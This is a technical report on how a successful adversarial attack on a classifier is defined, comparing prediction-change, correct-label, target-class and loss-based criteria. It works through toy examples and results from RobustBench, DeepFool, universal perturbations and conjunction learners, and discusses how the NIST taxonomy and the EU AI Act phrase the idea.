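# Defining a successful adversarial attack: prediction change compared with true-label, target-class and loss-based criteria

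## Attacks on classifiers and the question of what counts as success

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes its output wrong. The best-known attacks are on image recognition. The attacker changes a photograph's pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice, and a model that had classified the photograph correctly gives it a different label. The idea is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of such attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces work on fooling spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, how to attack neural networks using the model's gradients.

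Most papers on adversarial attacks report the percentage of inputs on which the attack succeeded or the model withstood it. That percentage depends on the rule for deciding whether one attack on one input succeeded, which readers can easily miss. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observed that authors often leave the definition of an adversarial example implicit, even though three definitions are in common use.

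### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. It computes a score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j, where zᵢ is the score for class i. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which also has the highest score because softmax preserves their order.

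Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives a photograph the scores 4.0 for "tabby", 3.0 for "Egyptian cat" and −1.0 for "school bus". The probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the label is "tabby". The label would be the same if the scores were 9, 3 and −1, because it changes only when another class has the highest score.

The model h gives a single label, h(x), to the original input x. The function c gives the correct label, y = c(x), though in practice y comes from whoever labelled the test set. The altered input is x'. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, t is that class.

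### Perturbations and budgets

The perturbation is the difference between x' and x. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation the test allows, so an attack must satisfy D(x, x') ≤ ε for some distance D. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

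A change can be small under one of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances and large under another. In a grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Brightening every pixel by 4/255 gives an L0 distance of 50,176, an L2 distance of about 3.5 and an L∞ distance of about 0.016. An L∞ budget of 4/255 therefore allows only the second change, while an L0 budget of ten pixels allows only the first.

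*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, sets an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this means a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. For CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten classes, it allows 8/255.

These figures depend on the assumption that a change this small does not alter the true class of the input, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Some limit is necessary because an attacker without one could replace the picture with a different picture, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. But the limit need not be a distance. For example, someone disguising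 malware can rewrite as much of the file as they like, provided the program still does its damage.

### Threat models and access

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as a component of any defence, arguing that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

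What should count as success depends on the attacker's goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes an untargeted goal, where any wrong label counts, from a targeted one, where the model must output a class the attacker chose. In this report's notation, these are h(x') ≠ y and h(x') = t. Some attackers have narrower goals, such as a malware author who wants a malicious program classified as benign but gains nothing from having a benign program classified as malicious.

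Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, and the main division is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to move the output as desired. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's scores or probabilities, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and hope that the result transfers to the target model. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

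Papers do not use these terms consistently. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classifies attacks that query the model as gray-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks, so two papers can each report a black-box success rate for quite different attackers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds limits on queries, computation and time to what should be stated, since each affects the measured result. Tests of defences mostly assume white-box access, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one without it, while a model that withstands a less informed attacker may still fail against a fully informed one.

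### An evaluation run from start to finish

RobustBench is a convenient example because it documents every step. The evaluator starts with a model whose parameters are known and a set of test images with their correct labels. For each image, AutoAttack searches within the budget for an altered version that the model misclassifies. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. An attack succeeds if h(x') ≠ y. The evaluator then reports robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

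In the 2021 version of the ranking, the leading CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 92.23% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 66.58%, which later models have exceeded. Out of every 10,000 images, the model misclassified 777 before the attack and another 2,565 under attack, and it still classified 6,658 correctly.

The 66.58% is an upper bound because a fifth attack may still succeed on an image where four attacks failed. A further attack did lower the figure to 66.56%. Croce and colleagues accept an upper bound because computing the exact value is intractable in general.

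### One photograph, four answers

The run above applied its success test without discussing it, but a single image shows that there was a choice of test to make. A photograph x shows a tabby cat, and the model correctly labels it "tabby". An attacker who wants the model to label it "school bus" alters the photograph within the budget, and the model now labels it "Egyptian cat". The table gives invented scores for the toy classifier, with a weaker alteration in the middle column for comparison.

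| | Original x | Weaker alteration | Altered x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tabby / Egyptian cat / school bus | 4.0 / 3.0 / −1.0 | 3.5 / 3.3 / −0.6 | 3.2 / 3.6 / 0.0 |
| Probability of "tabby" | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Probability of "Egyptian cat" | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Probability of "school bus" | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Predicted label | tabby | tabby | Egyptian cat |
| Loss on the correct label | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

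Did the prediction change? Yes, from "tabby" to "Egyptian cat".

The new label is also wrong, provided the altered photograph still shows a tabby. This answer agrees with the previous one only because the model labeled the original photograph correctly. Whether the label is wrong also depends on how specific it needs to be. Someone who only wants to know whether the picture shows a cat would not count the new label as an error.

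Did the attacker reach the target, "school bus"? No. Measured against that goal, "Egyptian cat" is as much of a failure as "tabby".

A loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The loss in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It rose from 0.32 to 0.93 under the stronger alteration and to 0.61 under the weaker one, which did not change the predicted label. An attacker who wanted the model to predict "school bus" would instead track the negative logarithm of the "school bus" probability. That loss fell from 5.32 to 4.13, so "school bus" became more probable, but the model still did not predict it.

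In real experiments, attacks often cause a model to mistake one kind of cat for another. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven image models of the day all classified correctly. They collected 289,244 altered versions that were each made by attacking one of the models and then fooled a different one. Of the 3,895 made from photographs of felines, 51.3% were classified as another of ImageNet's 13 feline classes. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the share would have been about 1%. Across all the altered images, roughly 71% received a label that was already among the five likeliest for the original photograph.

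Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether a switch between two similar classes should count as an adversarial success or a plausible mistake, and they leave the question open. Their results come from attacks transferred from one model to another, which produce a chosen class far less often than they cause an error of any kind. These results are therefore a poor guide to what a white-box attacker could do when aiming for a very different class.

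### Criterion, objective and statistic

Papers often conflate three things that the tabby example distinguishes. The success criterion is the yes-or-no rule for a single altered input, such as h(x') = t. The objective is the quantity that the attack tries to increase or decrease during its search. The statistic, such as robust accuracy, summarizes results over many inputs.

The predicted label is constant almost everywhere and changes abruptly between classes, so the gradient of a criterion based on it doesn't help the attacker decide which pixel to change. The attacker therefore optimises a separate, smoother objective and checks the criterion during the attack or at the end.

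An experiment by Carlini and Wagner on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how much the choice of objective matters. They held the criterion fixed, h(x') = t, and tried seven objectives. One was the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the target, with negative values set to zero. Another was the same expression with scores in place of probabilities. Both reach zero exactly when the target class ties or leads, so they have the same goal in principle. When the target was the hardest wrong digit for each image, the version with probabilities succeeded on 18% of images and the version with scores on 100%. Their explanation, which they work out for a closely related objective, is that probabilities barely respond to small changes near the original image and then respond very fast, so no fixed setting suits the whole search. These networks were small by later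 standards, but later work still used score differences, and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack optimises a loss built on them.

In the same experiment, the success rate also depended on how the target digit was chosen. With the probability objective and the same criterion, it was 18% for the hardest target, 44% for a target picked at random and 80% for the easiest. The average perturbation size can mislead even more. For the hardest targets, it was 2.93 with the objective that succeeded 18% of the time and 6.03 with the one that always succeeded. These averages cover only successful attacks, and the images left out are presumably the difficult ones, so comparing distances alone would make the less successful objective look twice as good.

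An attack's objective can differ from the criterion used to judge its success. In their study of ImageNet errors, Ozbulak and colleagues used attacks that pushed each photograph towards a selected class on one model. If a second model then gave the photograph a label that was neither the selected class nor the correct one, they counted the attack as an untargeted success.

Foolbox, a library for running attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), has the user choose the model, criterion, distance and attack separately. It came with five criteria. Two depend only on the predicted label, which must either differ from the original class or match the target class. A stricter one requires the original class to drop out of the model's top k guesses. The other two require the original class's probability to fall below a threshold or the target class's probability to rise above one. Rauber and colleagues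 ask users to state the criterion whenever they publish results. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that works with almost any criterion, smooth or not, as long as the attacker can start from an input that meets it.

Measures of robustness differ in how they use the success criterion. Carlini and colleagues describe two common ones. The first fixes the perturbation budget and averages the worst loss an attacker can cause on each input. It needs no yes-or-no rule for success unless the loss simply counts errors. The second averages the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each input, so success must be defined before the measure can be computed. They note that papers define success differently. Many count an attack only if the model classifies the original input x correctly, while some count x' as adversarial whenever the model classifies it differently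 from x.

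## The prediction-change test and why it is widely used

Under the prediction-change criterion, x' is adversarial whenever the model classifies it differently from x, or h(x') ≠ h(x). To apply it to one photograph, an evaluator runs the model on the original and the altered version and checks whether the two predicted labels differ, without using the correct label. The toy classifier's switch from "tabby" to "Egyptian cat" counts, and so would a switch from "school bus" to "tabby" on the same photograph.

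### Risk and robustness

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, gave the criterion this name and built two measures of a whole model on it. The prediction-change risk is the probability that an input drawn at random has at least one altered version within the budget that gets a different label:

Risk(ε) = Pr[ some x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε has h(x') ≠ h(x) ]

The prediction-change robustness is the expected distance from a random input to the nearest altered version with a different label:

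Robustness = E[ smallest D(x, x') at which h(x') ≠ h(x) ]

Diochnos and colleagues calculate risk and robustness for a classifier simple enough to check by hand. The input is a string of random bits, the distance is the number of bits the attacker flips, and the classifier outputs "yes" only if k particular bits are all 1. If k is 3, those bits have eight equally likely patterns. The pattern 111 gives "yes", and one flip changes that to "no". Every other pattern gives "no", and the attacker has to flip all of its zeros to get a "yes". Three patterns have one zero, three have two, and one has three. With a budget of one flip, the attacker can change the output on 4 of the 8 patterns, so the risk is 0.5. With two flips the risk is 7/8, and with three it is 1. The robustness, which is the average number of flips needed, is 13/8, or 1.625. For general k, the robustness is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, and the risk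 at a budget of r ≥ 1 flips is 2⁻ᵏ times the sum of the binomial coefficients C(k, i) for i from 0 to r.

Neither formula uses the correct rule, so the robustness is 1.625 whether the classifier is perfect or the right answer depends on three entirely different bits. The risk at a budget of zero is zero for every model, however inaccurate, because h(x) cannot differ from itself. With measures that use the correct label, the risk at a budget of zero is the model's ordinary error rate.

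Both definitions depend on whether a suitable x' exists, so real attacks give only a lower bound on the risk and upper bounds on the distances. Attacks likewise give only a bound on robust accuracy.

### From a chosen label to the fooling rate

Diochnos and colleagues list *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, among the papers that use the prediction-change definition. The same three researchers repeat the point in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), writing that many papers going back to the 2013 definitions compare the model only with itself and ignore the ground truth.

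The formula in the 2013 paper is different. Given an image x and a label l, Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation r, in L2 distance, such that h(x + r) = l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This is target-class success with t = l. They add that the problem is trivial if the model already labels x as l.

Their prose is less precise than their formula. In the introduction they write that an imperceptible perturbation can arbitrarily change the network's prediction. Later they describe an adversarial example as a correctly classified image altered so that the network misclassifies it. One of their tables reports the average distortion needed to reduce a network's accuracy to 0%, and measuring accuracy requires correct labels. The paper therefore offers support for at least three criteria. Their best-known pictures satisfy all of them, because AlexNet, an image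 classifier of the time, labelled the originals correctly and every altered version "ostrich".

Later authors have repeated the ambiguity. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) classes the formula as "the general targeted problem". Carlini and Wagner introduce it as a search for a similar image that the classifier labels differently, but then write the constraint with a fixed label l. The 2013 formula covers only one given label. The prediction-change reading still has some basis, because solving the problem once for every label other than h(x) and keeping the smallest perturbation gives the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. With ten classes, this takes nine searches.

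Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did write the prediction-change version down. They define the robustness of a model at x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to h(x + r) ≠ h(x)

and the robustness of the model as the average of Δ(x)/‖x‖₂, which expresses each perturbation as a fraction of the image's own size. Their algorithm, also called DeepFool, starts from a case with an exact answer. Take two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b whose sign decides the label. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20, the length of w is 5 and the distance is 4. The perturbation (−2.4, −3.2) brings the score to exactly zero, and DeepFool lengthens it by 2% to get across.

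A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the algorithm approximates it as flat near the current point, moves to that flat boundary, and repeats until the predicted label changes. With more than two classes, it moves towards the nearest approximated boundary. The algorithm does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, though its developers believe the result is close.

The reported averages cover whole test sets, including images that the networks misclassified before any attack. On ImageNet, CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of the images and scored 0.0027, while GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% and scored 0.0019, so the less accurate network looked more robust. The same happened with the two CIFAR-10 networks (0.030 with 22.6% errors against 0.023 with 11.5%), but not with the two MNIST networks. The averages don't show how much of this comes from wrong predictions that were hard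 to change. These are networks from 2015, and later image models make far fewer errors, which leaves less room for the effect.

The same paper's comparison with an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, may mix two criteria. This method takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, and the step size used was the smallest at which 90% of the data were "misclassified". If that word is meant literally, the older attack was judged against the correct labels and the other attack by whether the prediction changed.

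A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the fooling rate in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They look for a single perturbation v that works on most images. They require that v stay within a budget and that h(x + v) ≠ h(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, where 1 − δ is the desired fooling rate. To find v, they start from zero and go through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's predicted label, they use DeepFool to compute the smallest extra perturbation that would, add it to v, and shrink the result to fit the budget. They stop when enough predicted labels have changed, and they don't use the correct labels at any step.

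They then added v to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported the share whose label changed. With an L∞ budget of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the share ranged from 77.8% for the VGG-19 network to 93.7% for VGG-F. They use "misclassified" and "label change" interchangeably when discussing these numbers. Some later authors count only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

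The attack's fooling rate on CaffeNet was 93.3%, so 6.7% of the images kept their label. If CaffeNet's error rate was again 42.6%, the attack turned at most 57.4% of the images from right to wrong. At least 35.9% of all images were already misclassified and count as fooled because the attack changed their label. The attack probably corrected few of the misclassified images by accident, since in a GoogLeNet test the perturbed images were mostly assigned to a few dominant classes.

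### How good the reasons for it are

Wang and colleagues say the error-region criterion, h(x') ≠ c(x'), is usually impossible to measure because nobody has labelled the altered image x'. This is a good reason to avoid that criterion, but not to prefer prediction change over comparing h(x') with the original image's label. RobustBench makes that comparison, which needs only the labels already in the test set.

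The case for the prediction-change test is much stronger when the original input has no label either. A company that wants to test a deployed classifier on last week's traffic may have millions of inputs and no annotations, and the test works on all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could demonstrate their universal perturbation on mobile phone photographs that weren't part of any benchmark. Label errors can't distort the result, because the test doesn't use labels. This seems to be the best practical argument for the criterion, but it also creates a problem, because without labels the test can't detect whether the model's prediction is correct.

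The prediction-change test takes only two queries, but this saves less than it appears to. Comparing h(x') with a known label takes one query. Prediction change needs a second to replace the label, and most evaluators run the model on the original anyway to measure its ordinary accuracy. Most of the queries go into the search for x'. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes recent black-box attacks as relatively economical because they typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The test does make verification easy, because anyone with access to the model can confirm a claimed success from x and x' alone. This assumes that the model always gives the same label to the same input. If the model has a random component, two runs on the unaltered photograph may give different labels.

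The inputs to which a model gives one label form a region, and Δ(x) is by definition the distance from x to the edge of its region. Prediction change is therefore the natural criterion for studying the shape of the function h. It depends on nothing outside the model, and for a linear classifier Δ(x) has the closed formula that DeepFool starts from. Δ(x) is harder to interpret, because a large distance is a safety margin if x is correctly classified but means that the error extends a long way in every direction if x is misclassified. An average over both kinds of input combines safety margins with the extent of errors, as in the CaffeNet figure.

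### What a certificate promises

Where failed attacks leave the matter open, a certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can change the label at x:

for every x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε, h(x') = h(x)

A robustness certificate proves that no perturbation within a given size changes the prediction. This is the exact negation of prediction-change success, which is one more reason the criterion is popular. In the linear example, a perturbation r changes the score by w·r, which is at most 5 times the length of r. The score starts at 20, so no perturbation shorter than 4 can bring it to zero. This proof requires neither running an attack nor knowing the correct label.

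For neural networks the proof is harder, and Vassilev and colleagues describe two approaches. One, formal verification, analyzes the network mathematically for all inputs in the region together. An early system, Reluplex, did this for small networks with a solver for logical constraints. Another, AI2, used abstract interpretation, which follows a set of possible inputs through the network at once. It was the first to handle convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time. Later systems handle larger networks, but the computation they need and the kinds of operation they support still limit them.

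Randomized smoothing avoids the size problem by changing the model. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs h on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. Moving the input slightly changes the label frequencies only slightly, so a label with a clear lead remains the most frequent within a calculable distance. The method works on networks trained on ImageNet and gives guarantees in L2 distance, though typically only for some of the test inputs. These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to h, and they hold with high probability rather than certainty because the evaluator estimates the frequencies by sampling.

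For a particular input, distance metric and budget, a certificate is stronger evidence of robustness than any number of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the certified label may be wrong. Suppose a model labels a scan of a malignant tumour "benign", and a verifier proves that the label is constant within the budget. The proof is valid, but it shows that the model will miss the tumour on every version of the scan within the budget. An evaluator who wants a guarantee of correctness has to check separately that h(x) = y. If it does, the certificate guarantees that the model keeps the correct label throughout the certified region.

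This may explain why, as Wang and colleagues observe, measures of robustness at a single input usually use prediction change, while adversarial accuracy, which covers a whole test set, uses the correct label. Someone verifying one input can tell whether the label is right by looking at it, but nobody does that for 10,000 inputs.

### A model that no attack can beat

A model that answers "cat" to every image is wrong on 900 images in a test set of 1,000 with 100 from each of ten classes, including cats. Its prediction-change risk is still zero at every budget, because no alteration of an image changes its answer. Its robustness, measured as the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, is infinite because no such input exists. A verifier could trivially certify all 1,000 images.

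If an ordinary classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 images right and an attack changes 400 of its predictions, it does worse than the constant model on the prediction-change test, because 40% of its inputs are vulnerable, compared with none for the constant model. Yet under attack it still classifies at least 500 images correctly, while the constant model classifies 100 correctly.

Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to a probabilistic version of the test, which replaces the attacker with random noise and scores a model by the probability that its predicted label changes. A trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction gets a perfect score. They replace h(x) with the true label, which gives a constant model an error of 90% on ten balanced classes.

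No one would deploy a model that gives every input the same label, and any evaluator who also reports ordinary accuracy will notice it. A defence that makes a network less responsive to its input is a milder version of the same problem, but more worrying. It will tend to lower the fooling rate whether or not the network has learned anything about the classes, and the fooling rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images with universal perturbations added, its fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Its error rate on ordinary images rose slightly, which they had to measure separately and mention in a footnote.

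The criterion also counts corrections as successes. If the model labels a photograph of an Egyptian cat "tabby" and the altered version "Egyptian cat", the attack counts as a success even though it corrected the model's mistake. With only two classes, every attack that changes a wrong prediction corrects it, as long as the alteration doesn't change the true class. Suppose a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 emails correctly and an attack changes its answer on all 100. The prediction-change rate is 100%, but ten of those successes are emails that the filter now classifies correctly. With more classes, an attack can also replace one wrong label with another, which leaves the user no worse off.

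Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, 2019) argue that an input the model gets wrong before any attack is an ordinary classification error and should not be called adversarial. They report that existing work defines an adversarial perturbation as one that changes the classifier's output, but the training objective they quote from that work compares the output with the correct label y.

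The importance of this distinction depends on the model's accuracy, because the disputed inputs are those the model misclassifies before the attack. The share of inputs on which an attack changes the prediction can therefore exceed the share it turns from right to wrong by at most the model's ordinary error rate. In the DeepFool experiments, that limit is one percentage point for the MNIST network with 1% error and more than forty for CaffeNet. The two shares are equal when the model classifies every input correctly before the attack, and if the perturbations also never change the true class, prediction change is the same as misclassification.

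### Changed outputs or mistakes in official definitions

The NIST taxonomy, an official text that could in principle settle which criterion people should mean, uses both prediction change and misclassification. In its section on evasion attacks, Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice, which is prediction change with a target added. A page later, they describe the attacker's main challenge as finding a perturbation that changes a sample's "classification label", without mentioning a target or the right answer. The next paragraph describes untargeted attacks as ones that lead to "any other incorrect class". The glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that induces "misclassification or misbehavior". The taxonomy also describes universal perturbations as inducing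 misclassification, although the original definition requires only a change of label.

The difference does not matter for most of the attacks in the taxonomy, because the intended case is an image that the model originally classified correctly and that people still recognise after the attack. But the taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance from NIST, does not give evaluators a rule for counting successes.

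Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Its paragraph 5, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 15* page as of April 2026, also uses both ideas. It first requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This includes any change in output, whether the new output is right or wrong. It then calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and gives adversarial examples as the instance. Here the output must be wrong, or the attacker must at least intend it to be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, leans towards the first idea and treats robustness problems as "unintended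 changes in model outputs", whether or not an attacker causes them.

A constant classifier would satisfy the phrase about altered outputs on its own, but not Article 15 as a whole, which separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and obliges providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. The Article prescribes no formula for robustness. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so whoever writes those will choose between the two criteria. They have some time before the Act's high-risk obligations apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the existing product legislation in Annex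 I.

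## Comparing the new prediction with the correct label

The prediction-change test cannot distinguish an attack that makes a correct prediction wrong from one that makes a wrong prediction correct. Distinguishing them requires a correct label, but the original input x and the altered input x' may have different correct labels. Diochnos and colleagues organise their taxonomy of definitions around this point. In each of the three main definitions, the attacker succeeds when the prediction h(x') differs from an expected answer, but the expected answer varies between definitions.

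| Criterion | The attack succeeds if | Correct label the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x') ≠ h(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) | that of the original input |
| Error region | h(x') ≠ c(x') | that of the altered input |

The term "corrupted instance" goes back to Feige, Mansour and Schapire, who studied classifiers that receive a damaged version of an input and have to recover the label of the undamaged one. In that setting, the correct answer is c(x), however x has been changed to produce x'. Under the error-region criterion, an attacker succeeds by moving x into the error region, the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong. The attacker can do this by changing either the model's answer or the correct answer while the other stays the same.

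In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) name the two criteria after the "ball", the set of all x' within the budget. They call the corrupted-instance criterion "constant in the ball", because a model withstands every attack only if it gives the label c(x) everywhere in the ball. The error-region criterion is "exact in the ball", because the model then has to match the correct rule everywhere in the ball.

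Each criterion has a risk, defined in the same way as the prediction-change risk:

Corrupted-instance risk(ε) = Pr[ some x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε has h(x') ≠ c(x) ]

Error-region risk(ε) = Pr[ some x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

The original x is within every budget, so if the model gets x wrong, the unchanged x counts as a successful attack under both formulas. Robustness under each formula is again the average distance from a random input to the nearest success, and an input the model already gets wrong contributes zero. A hybrid definition from Suggala and colleagues requires h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x').

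### When the criteria agree

If the model classifies an original input x correctly, then h(x) = c(x), so for any altered input x', h(x') ≠ h(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x) are the same condition. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria are therefore equivalent for every input that the model originally classifies correctly, whatever the budget. If the alteration does not change the correct label, then c(x') = c(x), so h(x') ≠ c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x') are the same condition. The corrupted-instance and error-region criteria are therefore equivalent for every input whose correct label is constant within the budget. When both assumptions hold, all three criteria are equivalent for every attack. Diochnos and colleagues call these assumptions initial correctness and "truth proximity".

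The same argument limits the gaps between the risks when the assumptions hold for most inputs but not all. Prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk differ by at most the ordinary error rate, as in the previous section. Corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk can differ only through inputs that have an x' with a different correct label within the budget, so the gap is at most the share of such inputs. An evaluator can estimate the error rate from any labelled test set. The share of such inputs is much harder to estimate, and most evaluations assume it is zero.

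An anonymous NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues wrote that the error-region definition differs from earlier ones only when a small change to the input can alter the correct class, whereas work on adversarial examples typically concerns changes that leave it the same. This is accurate for the corrupted-instance criterion, but for the error-region definition to match prediction change, the model must also classify the original input correctly. In a follow-up paper, the same three researchers (Mahloujifar and colleagues) largely concede the reviewer's point, writing that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. The case for the distinction therefore depends on problems where a few small changes can turn one class into another.

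### Four inputs worked by hand

The smallest such problem has two bits. The correct label is the first bit, c = x₁. The model has learned a rule that is too strict, h = x₁ AND x₂, which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. The four inputs are equally likely, and the attacker may flip one bit. The model is wrong only on 10, where it outputs 0 and the correct label is 1.

| Input | h | c | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
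|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes, at 10 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | yes, at 11 | yes, at 11 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | yes, at 11 | yes, without a flip | yes, without a flip |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes, at 01 or 10 | yes, at 01 or 10 | yes, at 10 |

Each criterion counts three of the four inputs, so all three risks are 3/4, but the criteria don't all count the same inputs. Prediction change and corrupted instance count 01, 10 and 11, while error region counts 00, 10 and 11. An evaluator who saw only the totals would miss this difference.

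Suppose the attacker flips the first bit of the input 00. The correct label becomes 1 but the model still answers 0, so the attacker has produced an error without changing the prediction. The attack fails under both of the other criteria, because the model's answer is still the correct label for the original input.

If the attacker flips the first bit of 01, the input becomes 11, and both the model's answer and the correct label change from 0 to 1. The model's new answer is correct, but the attack counts as successful under two of the three criteria. The same happens if the attacker flips the first bit of 11, although flipping the second bit instead would cause a real error.

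On input 10, the model's original prediction is wrong, and the only flip that changes the prediction corrects it. The prediction-change criterion counts this input as a successful attack because the flip changes the prediction, even though the new one is correct, while the other two criteria count it because the original prediction was wrong.

The robustness measures differ on average as well as on individual inputs. For the inputs in table order, the distances to the nearest changed prediction are 2, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.25. The distances are 2, 1, 0 and 1 under corrupted instance and 1, 2, 0 and 1 under error region, and both average 1. Prediction change gives the higher average because it still requires the prediction to change at input 10, which the model already misclassifies.

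### Conjunctions of any length

The rule x₁ AND x₂ is a monotone conjunction, a function that answers "yes" only if every bit in some chosen set is 1. The classifier with k relevant bits in the previous section was another. Diochnos and colleagues work out all three measures for the case where both the model and the correct rule are monotone conjunctions and the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. They write |h| for the number of bits in the model's conjunction and |c| for the number in the correct one. When h and c differ, the average number of flips that an attacker needs satisfies:

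- prediction change: exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), the formula from the previous section
- corrupted instance: between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2
- error region: between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and 1 + min(|h|, |c|)

The length of the correct rule does not appear in the first two lines because the attacker there mainly has to set the bits in the model's conjunction to 1. To reach the error region, the attacker needs an input that satisfies one conjunction and not the other, and satisfying the shorter one usually takes the fewest flips. If the resulting input also satisfies the longer one, one more flip makes the longer one false. The error-region bounds therefore depend on the smaller of the two lengths, and the upper bound has an extra 1 for the additional flip.

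To bring the risk to 1, an attacker needs |h| flips under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition, but 1 + min(|h|, |c|) flips always suffice under the error-region definition. With a 100-bit model h and a 20-bit correct rule c, these budgets are 100 and 21 flips.

The lower bounds are loose, and the proofs cover any pair of conjunctions, including pairs that no sensible learning algorithm would produce. Diochnos and colleagues therefore also ran two standard learning algorithms and attacked the conjunctions they learned.

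### Two algorithms that learn the same rules

FIND-S starts with the conjunction of all the bits. For each training example labelled "yes", it removes every bit that is 0 in that example, since such a bit cannot belong to the correct rule. It ignores examples labelled "no". In the experiment the inputs had 100 bits, and the algorithm received 7,232 random examples, enough to guarantee an ordinary error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Diochnos and colleagues tried 30 lengths for the correct rule, from 1 bit to 100. For each length they made 500 runs, each with a new random rule and a new training sample. In each run they estimated the learned model's robustness by attacking another 10,000 random inputs.

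For a correct rule of 20 bits, prediction-change robustness and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50 flips. Error-region robustness was about 10.

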